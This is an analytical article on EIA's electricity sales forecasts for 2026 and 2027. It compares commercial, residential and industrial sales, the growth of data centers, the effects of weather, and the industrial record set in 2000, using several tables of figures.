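EIA's forecasts for 2026 missed in both directions. The fairest comparison is growth from 2024 to 2026, because it removes the effect of EIA's later revision to 2024:

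| Edition | Growth in commercial sales, 2024 to 2026 (BkWh, calculated) |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 58 |
| Mid-2025 | 109 |
| January 2026 | 71 |
| November 2026 | 106 |

If the November figure holds, the mid-2025 forecast was almost exactly right. The January forecast that replaced it was 35 BkWh too low, even though EIA had several more months of data by then.

The regional forecasts also contained errors that partly canceled out. In April 2025, EIA expected total sales in West South Central to reach 768 BkWh in 2026. By August 2026, it had lowered that forecast only slightly, to 765 BkWh, but it had raised its commercial forecast by 17.5 BkWh and cut its industrial forecast by 15.7 BkWh.

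EIA may have expected industrial growth that didn't happen while underestimating data centers. Alternatively, it may have anticipated the right large customers but put some of them in the wrong sector. In that case, about a third of the 53 BkWh increase in the national commercial forecast between those editions would reflect classification rather than unexpected demand. The sales tables don't identify individual customers, so they can't be used to tell which explanation is correct.

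This record covers only a few years and one unusual period of growth, so it supports only a rough margin of error. EIA forecasts made with a year or more to go have missed commercial growth by 25 to 50 BkWh. In November of the forecast year, the remaining error should be closer to 10 or 20 BkWh, most of it from the last four months and the next annual survey.

### Whether announced projects inflate the forecast

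Developers announce more data centers than they build. A company can request power for the same project from several utilities and then choose one, or reserve enough capacity for a full campus years before it installs servers. Some projects also fail to find tenants or financing. If utilities count all these requests as future demand, grid operators' forecasts will be too high, and so will any EIA forecast that relies on them.

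Texas provides the best evidence for this concern. In mid-2025, EIA expected West South Central to account for 67% of the national increase in commercial and industrial sales in 2026. The growth rates in that edition imply an increase of about 70 BkWh for the region. In August 2026, EIA expected an increase of about 21 BkWh, even before making most of its cut for the pause. A pause in August could remove only a few BkWh from 2026 sales, so most of the shortfall must have other causes, such as delayed or canceled projects or weak industrial demand.

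Total sales in the region did not grow in the first half of 2026, according to EIA's August figures. Commercial sales rose by 6%, which suggests that data centers were still expanding, but lower residential and industrial sales offset the increase. Although 6% is fast growth for commercial customers, it is far from enough to put the whole Texas grid on course for the 10% annual growth that EIA had forecast in February.

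EIA's national commercial forecasts have more often been too low than too high, which is the main evidence against the idea that EIA simply adds up announcements. Doing so should have made its forecasts for 2025 too high. The short forecast horizon also reduces the risk of overestimating, because a data center that will use a lot of electricity within a year is usually already under construction. Grid operators control when large customers can connect, so they can delay projects that the power supply cannot support.

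Both arguments can be right, each about a different forecast. EIA overestimated growth in Texas and underestimated commercial growth in much of the rest of the country. A national total can therefore look accurate even when the forecast for the region with the most announced projects is far off.

Announcements have little influence on the 2026 figure of 1,557 BkWh, because most of it is already reported sales, but they matter much more for 2027. EIA cut its forecast of commercial sales growth in 2027 from 5.3% (about 81 BkWh) in May to 2.8% (about 43 BkWh) by October. Some of the lost growth could return if Texas starts connecting new data centers again, but only from projects that are ready to use the power.

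## How residential and industrial sales compare

EIA expects commercial customers to buy 11 BkWh (0.7%) more electricity than households in 2026. That would be the first time they have bought more since EIA began collecting the data, according to the American Public Power Association. EIA expects industrial customers to buy 1,061 BkWh, just short of their 2000 record. Both gaps are small enough that weather or a routine revision could erase them.

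### Residential and commercial sales since 2000

The table's figures for 2016 through 2023 come from EIA's August 2026 sales table. Those for 2000 and 2010 are approximate values from EIA's historical series, and the last two rows match the November forecast.

| BkWh | Residential | Commercial | Residential lead | Industrial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1,192 | 1,159 | 33 | 1,064 |
| 2010 | 1,446 | 1,330 | 116 | 971 |
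| 2016 | 1,411 | 1,367 | 44 | 977 |
| 2017 | 1,379 | 1,353 | 26 | 984 |
| 2018 | 1,469 | 1,382 | 87 | 1,001 |
| 2020 | 1,465 | 1,287 | 177 | 959 |
| 2023 | 1,450 | 1,408 | 42 | 1,009 |
| 2025 | about 1,520 | 1,503 | about 17 | about 1,050 |
| 2026 forecast | 1,546 | 1,557 | −11 | 1,061 |

Residential electricity sales rose well above industrial sales in the 2000s, as the population grew, new houses were larger, and many people moved to southern states where homes need air conditioning for much of the year. A hot summer widened the gap in 2010.

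Residential sales then stopped growing for most of a decade, even though the number of homes kept rising. More efficient appliances and lighting were a large part of the reason. An LED bulb of about 9 watts gives as much light as an old 60-watt bulb. Commercial sales were also nearly flat, because offices and shops switched to more efficient lighting and equipment.

The gap between residential and commercial sales widened again in 2020, when the pandemic kept people home and closed businesses. By 2023 it was back to 42 BkWh, almost the same as in 2016, so nearly all of the lasting change has come since 2023. Commercial sales rise by 149 BkWh between 2023 and 2026, mostly because of data centers, while residential sales rise by 96 BkWh.

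An increase of 96 BkWh in three years is fast by the standards of the previous decade. Part of it is a recovery from 2023, when mild weather helped cut residential sales by 59 BkWh. Growth in the number of households also contributes. The sales and average use in EIA's April 2025 forecast imply 142.4 million residential customers in 2024 and 144.9 million in 2026. At 2024 usage, the additional 2.5 million customers would buy about 26 BkWh.

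Electric heating and electric cars also add to residential sales. If drivers do 80% of their charging at home, each additional million electric cars adds about 2.9 BkWh a year. Higher prices give households a reason to use less. EIA expects the average residential price to reach 18.2 cents per kilowatthour in 2026, up from 16.5 cents in 2024.

### Rooftop solar and the difference between sales and use

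Rooftop solar lowers residential sales more than commercial sales. In April 2025, EIA expected small solar systems to generate 71 BkWh at homes and 28 BkWh at commercial sites in 2026. Adding that output to the November sales figures gives 1,617 BkWh for households and 1,585 BkWh for commercial customers. Commercial sites also generate about 17 BkWh in their own larger plants. Including it would raise the commercial total to 1,602 BkWh, still 15 BkWh below the household total.

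However, the calculation counts some electricity twice. Homes send part of their solar power to the grid, and utilities sell it to other customers. EIA's sales figures also include the electricity that homes buy from companies that own the rooftop systems, according to a note in the EIA forecast tables. If only half of the solar output is missing from sales, commercial customers are ahead by about 6 BkWh.

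If data centers have gas plants that EIA does not know about, their output would add to the commercial total. The two sectors therefore use nearly the same amount of electricity overall, and the new commercial lead is clearest in purchased electricity.

### How the expected year of overtaking changed

EIA has revised its forecast several times for when commercial sales would pass residential sales. In April 2025, it expected residential sales to remain higher through 2026. In the edition that the American Public Power Association covered later that year, EIA expected commercial sales to be higher in 2026.

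The January figures in the table come from DiSavino (2026), and the July figures come from 财联社's *EIA大幅下调油价预期，预计美国今明两年用电需求创新高* (2026), a Chinese news report on that month's outlook. The September figures for households and industry are calculated from EIA's published total and growth rates.

| Edition | Residential sales in 2026 (BkWh) | Commercial sales in 2026 (BkWh) | Commercial lead (BkWh, calculated) | Source |
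|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 1,523 | 1,492 | −31 | EIA |
| January 2026 | 1,519 | 1,522 | 3 | DiSavino |
| February | 1,541 | 1,520 | −21 | Reuters |
| April | 1,520 | 1,528 | 8 | Reuters |
| May | 1,524 | 1,527 | 3 | Reuters |
| June | 1,512 | 1,547 | 35 | DiSavino |
| July | 1,508 | 1,550 | 42 | 财联社 |
| September | about 1,527 | 1,542 | about 15 | EIA |
| November | 1,546 | 1,557 | 11 | 吳 |

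In May 2026, EIA described the two sectors as about equal in 2026, at roughly 1,530 BkWh each, and expected commercial sales to move ahead in 2027. Its figures put commercial sales 3 BkWh higher in 2026, but a difference that small means little in a forecast. In June, EIA revised the gap to 35 BkWh and expected commercial sales to move ahead in 2026 instead.

Commercial sales' forecast lead over residential sales has shrunk by 31 BkWh since July because EIA raised its residential forecast by 38 BkWh, more than it raised its commercial forecast. Hotter weather was probably the main reason for the residential increase. In August, EIA expected the summer to have 2% more cooling degree days than the summer of 2025. By November, it expected the full year to have 10.4% more than 2025.

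### Why residential sales depend more on the weather

Heating and cooling make up a larger share of electricity use in homes than in commercial buildings. On a hot afternoon, an air conditioner can use more electricity than everything else in the house combined. A supermarket runs its refrigerators and lights in any weather, and a data center runs its servers day and night.

Between April and July 2025, residential sales rose by 71 BkWh and commercial sales by 32 BkWh. In the mild months of spring and fall, commercial customers already buy more electricity than households. In April 2026, they bought 20 BkWh more.

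Cold weather also affects residential sales. Natural gas and propane heat around half of US homes, according to EIA, and most of the rest use electricity. Households bought 10 BkWh more in January 2025 than in January 2024, then 7 BkWh less in January 2026. A single winter month can therefore change residential sales by almost as much as the entire commercial lead.

The swings can be much larger over a full year. In 2018, which had a hot summer and a colder winter than 2017, residential sales rose by 90 BkWh and commercial sales by 29 BkWh. The residential increase was about eight times the lead that EIA now expects.

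### Whether weather could reverse the 2026 result

The hot summer of 2026 narrowed the lead of commercial sales over residential sales. Heat probably added about 7 BkWh to commercial sales for the year. Residential sales rise about 2.2 times as much as commercial sales between spring and midsummer, so the same heat would have added about 15 BkWh to them. Without the heat, the commercial lead would have been about 19 BkWh. If cooling degree days had risen twice as much, the lead would have been only about 3 BkWh.

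EIA reported that residential sales in August 2026 were 7.9%, or about 12 BkWh, higher than in August 2025, while commercial sales rose by about 7 BkWh. Residential sales increased more despite a year of data center growth. Cooling degree days rose in 45 states, including by 72% in Maryland and Rhode Island.

Cold weather in November and December could still affect the result. EIA's November forecast assumes a warm fourth quarter, with 1,331 heating degree days, 8% below the 10-year average. October was already warmer than average. If November and December were average, they would have about 85 more heating degree days than EIA assumed.

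In February 2026, EIA raised its forecast of heating degree days for the year from 3,915 to 4,084 and its forecast of residential sales by 22 BkWh, or 0.13 BkWh per additional degree day. By this rough measure, another 85 degree days would add 11 BkWh to residential sales and erase the commercial lead.

The real effect would probably be much smaller. EIA changed other inputs in February, and by April it had reversed almost all of the increase in residential sales. Cold weather also raises commercial sales a little, and some December electricity use appears on January bills. Average weather at the end of the year would therefore probably narrow commercial sales' lead without eliminating it, but an unusually cold December could push residential sales back above commercial sales.

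The next annual survey could also change the comparison. The last one raised the estimates of 2025 sales by about 10 BkWh for the commercial sector and about 5 BkWh for the residential sector, so a similar revision would widen the commercial lead.

### Sales so far in 2026

Households were still ahead in the latest monthly data, buying 1,060.0 BkWh from January through August compared with 1,041.1 BkWh for commercial customers. But commercial customers will probably buy more than households in the remaining months, as they did by 27 BkWh from September through December 2025.

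| BkWh | January–August 2026 | Rest of 2026, implied by the November forecast | September–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residential | 1,060.0 | 486 | 465 |
| Commercial | 1,041.1 | 516 | 492 |
| Commercial lead | −18.9 | 30 | 27 |

To match the forecast, commercial sales need to lead by 30 BkWh in the last four months of the year. That is only slightly more than their lead in the same months of 2025, and data centers have grown since then.

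The implied totals for both sectors look high. Residential sales would have to be 4.5% above the same months of 2025, after growing by only about 1% through August, even though EIA expects a warm fourth quarter. This may be because EIA's forecast uses higher figures for the first eight months than its October release, which came from an incomplete sample. If so, part of the implied increase occurred in those eight months.

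Comparing 12-month totals avoids the seasonal pattern. Based on EIA's August table, residential sales still exceeded commercial sales by 0.6 BkWh in the 12 months through April 2026. Commercial sales were higher by 1.7 BkWh in the 12 months through May and by 6.3 BkWh in the 12 months through June. Adding data from the October release extends the commercial lead to about 8 BkWh in the 12 months through August. Commercial sales have not yet exceeded residential sales in a calendar year.

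### Why EIA expects residential sales to fall in 2027

EIA expects residential sales to fall by about 8 BkWh in 2027, to roughly 1,538 BkWh, because it forecasts a milder summer. It also forecasts a 5.6% rise in heating degree days, which offsets some of the milder summer's effect.

The September forecast implied that residential sales would rise by about 6 BkWh in 2027, to 1,533 BkWh, so EIA's expectation for 2027 has barely changed. The November forecast shows a decline mainly because EIA raised its 2026 figure after a hot summer. The decline does not mean that EIA expects a lasting drop in household demand.

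Commercial sales would be about 1,600 BkWh in 2027, roughly 62 BkWh more than residential sales. Weather alone would be unlikely to reverse that lead, because residential sales would have to rise about as much as they did in 2018, and a hot summer would also raise commercial sales.

### Industrial sales and the 2000 record

Industrial customers bought a record 1,064 BkWh in 2000, according to DiSavino. The November forecast for 2026 is 3 BkWh, or 0.3%, below that. The annual survey raised the figure for 2025 industrial sales by roughly 7 BkWh, so a similar revision to 2026 would set a new record.

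Industrial sales fell sharply after 2000, dropping to about 997 BkWh in 2001, when the country was in a recession and high power prices on the West Coast led many aluminum smelters to shut down. They reached a low of about 917 BkWh in 2009, during the financial crisis, and fell again in 2020, during the pandemic.

Recessions explain the sudden drops, and factory closures help explain the slow recovery in sales. Aluminum smelters, for example, use about 15,000 kilowatthours to make a metric ton. The United States made roughly 3.7 million tons of new aluminum in 2000 and now makes less than 1 million tons a year. That decline cut annual electricity use by about 40 BkWh, though some smelters generated part of their own power. Textile and paper mills also closed, and the remaining factories installed more efficient motors and lighting.

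Industrial electricity sales have recovered fairly steadily since 2020, rising from 959 BkWh that year to 1,035 BkWh in 2024, above their pre-pandemic level. From 2017 to 2025, they grew about 6% even before the latest revision, while the index of industrial production in EIA's November forecast rose only 1.2%.

A shift toward activities that use a lot of electricity would explain that difference. Oil and gas companies use electric pumps and compressors, in some cases replacing engines that burned fuel at the well. ENGIE's *Electricity Outlook 2026–2027* (2026), an energy supplier's summary of EIA's forecast, links industrial growth in West South Central partly to oil and gas extraction. EIA also cites manufacturing growth in Texas. Some of the increase could come from data centers that electricity sellers classify as industrial customers.

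Industrial sales through August 2026 were only about 0.9% higher than a year earlier, and August sales fell by 1.5%. One possible cause of the August drop is maintenance at Freeport LNG, a Texas plant that liquefies natural gas for export. The maintenance began on July 10, and EIA expected it to last until late August. The plant's electric compressors draw roughly 700 megawatts at full output, so shutting all of them for a month would lower sales by about 0.5 BkWh, around a third of the August drop.

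### Problems with comparing industrial sales to 2000

The gap of 3 BkWh understates how far industrial electricity use remains below its old peak, because factories now generate less of their own power. If a paper mill shuts down its generator and buys the same electricity from a utility, industrial sales rise but use does not. Direct use was about 171 BkWh in 2000 in EIA's historical series, compared with about 135 BkWh in 2026, with most of it at industrial sites in both years. Adding all of it to industrial sales gives 1,235 BkWh in 2000 and 1,196 BkWh in 2026, a difference of 39 BkWh, or 3%.

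EIA also changed its sector definitions in 2003. Until then, an "other" sector included sales for street lighting, public authorities and railways. EIA moved street lighting and public authorities to the commercial sector and created the transportation sector for railways. Where sellers had reported farm and irrigation sales separately, EIA moved those sales to the industrial sector.

The old industrial figure for 2000 therefore leaves out some irrigation that would count as industrial today. The amount is uncertain, but industrial sales rose by about 22 BkWh between 2002 and 2003, when factory output hardly grew. If the new definition caused that entire increase, the 2000 peak would be about 1,086 BkWh on the current definition. The adjustment is probably smaller, since some of the increase may have been real growth.

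The change matters less when comparing households with commercial customers. EIA's historical series adds the former "other" customers, except railways, to commercial sales before 2003. This raises the 2000 commercial figure by roughly 100 BkWh, to the 1,159 BkWh in the table. Households still bought more electricity, although their lead narrowed to about 11 BkWh in 2001.

### How the industrial forecast for 2026 fell

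In April 2025, EIA expected industrial sales to reach 1,082 BkWh in 2026, well above the record. The forecast has since fallen by 21 BkWh, although it did not fall in every edition.

| Edition | Industrial sales in 2026 (BkWh) | Compared with the 2000 record (BkWh, calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 1,082 | +18 |
| January 2026 | 1,069 | +5 |
| February | 1,063 | −1 |
| April | 1,053 | −11 |
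| June | 1,066 | +2 |
| July | 1,065 | +1 |
| September | about 1,059 (calculated) | −5 |
| November | 1,061 | −3 |

About half of the decline comes from a lower figure for 2025. EIA originally expected 2025 sales of 1,059 BkWh, and in December 2025 it expected 1,055 BkWh, according to Reuters' *US power use to reach record highs in 2025 and 2026* (2025). The August 2026 sales table put the total at 1,042 BkWh. The annual survey then raised it to about 1,050 BkWh, so some of the apparent shortfall came from missing data.

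The other half comes from slower growth in 2026. EIA originally expected industrial sales to rise by 23 BkWh that year and now expects a rise of roughly 11 to 13 BkWh. From 2024 to 2026, industrial sales grow by about 26 BkWh, around half the growth EIA expected in April 2025.

Texas and its neighbors account for much of the error. In the April 2025 edition, EIA expected industrial sales to grow by 50 BkWh between 2024 and 2026, with 32 BkWh of that in West South Central. West North Central, which runs from the Dakotas to Missouri, came next with 6 BkWh. Because the forecast relied so heavily on one region, delays at a few large projects there could make it too high.

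Sales may break the 2000 record in 2027 anyway. EIA's October growth rate implies sales of about 1,090 BkWh, which would exceed that record even if the 2003 change in definitions accounts for the full 22 BkWh.

### How much each sector adds to demand

Commercial customers account for more than half of the growth in sales in both 2026 and 2027, but the ranking of the residential and industrial sectors reverses between the two years. The table compares the shares in EIA's September forecast with those implied by the November forecast. The November shares for 2027 are based on the October growth rates and the assumption that direct use does not change.

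| Share of growth in total sales | 2026, September edition | 2026, November edition (calculated) | 2027, September edition | 2027, November edition (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 63% | 59% | 56% | 68% |
| Industrial | 22% | 12% | 36% | 45% |
| Residential | 15% (calculated) | 29% | 8% (calculated) | −13% |

In the November forecast, residential sales grow by about 26 BkWh in 2026, more than twice as much as industrial sales. The hot summer probably explains a large part of that increase. In 2027, industrial sales grow by about 29 BkWh while residential sales fall.

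Data centers probably account for 34 to 47 BkWh of the growth in commercial sales in 2026, or about 40% to 50% of the 90 BkWh increase in total US consumption. They are probably the largest single source of growth, but households, industry and other businesses together add about as much or more. These figures therefore don't support the claim that data centers alone are driving record demand.

Total electricity consumption would set a record in 2026 even if data centers had bought no more electricity than in 2025. It would be 4,259 to 4,272 BkWh, above the 2025 record of 4,216 BkWh. Also removing the roughly 22 BkWh that the hot summer added to residential and commercial sales would leave at least 4,237 BkWh, still a record.

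Without additional purchases by data centers, electricity consumption would rise by 1.0% to 1.3% in 2026 instead of 2.1%. That would still be faster than the average growth in total electricity sales between 2016 and 2023, which was 0.4% a year.
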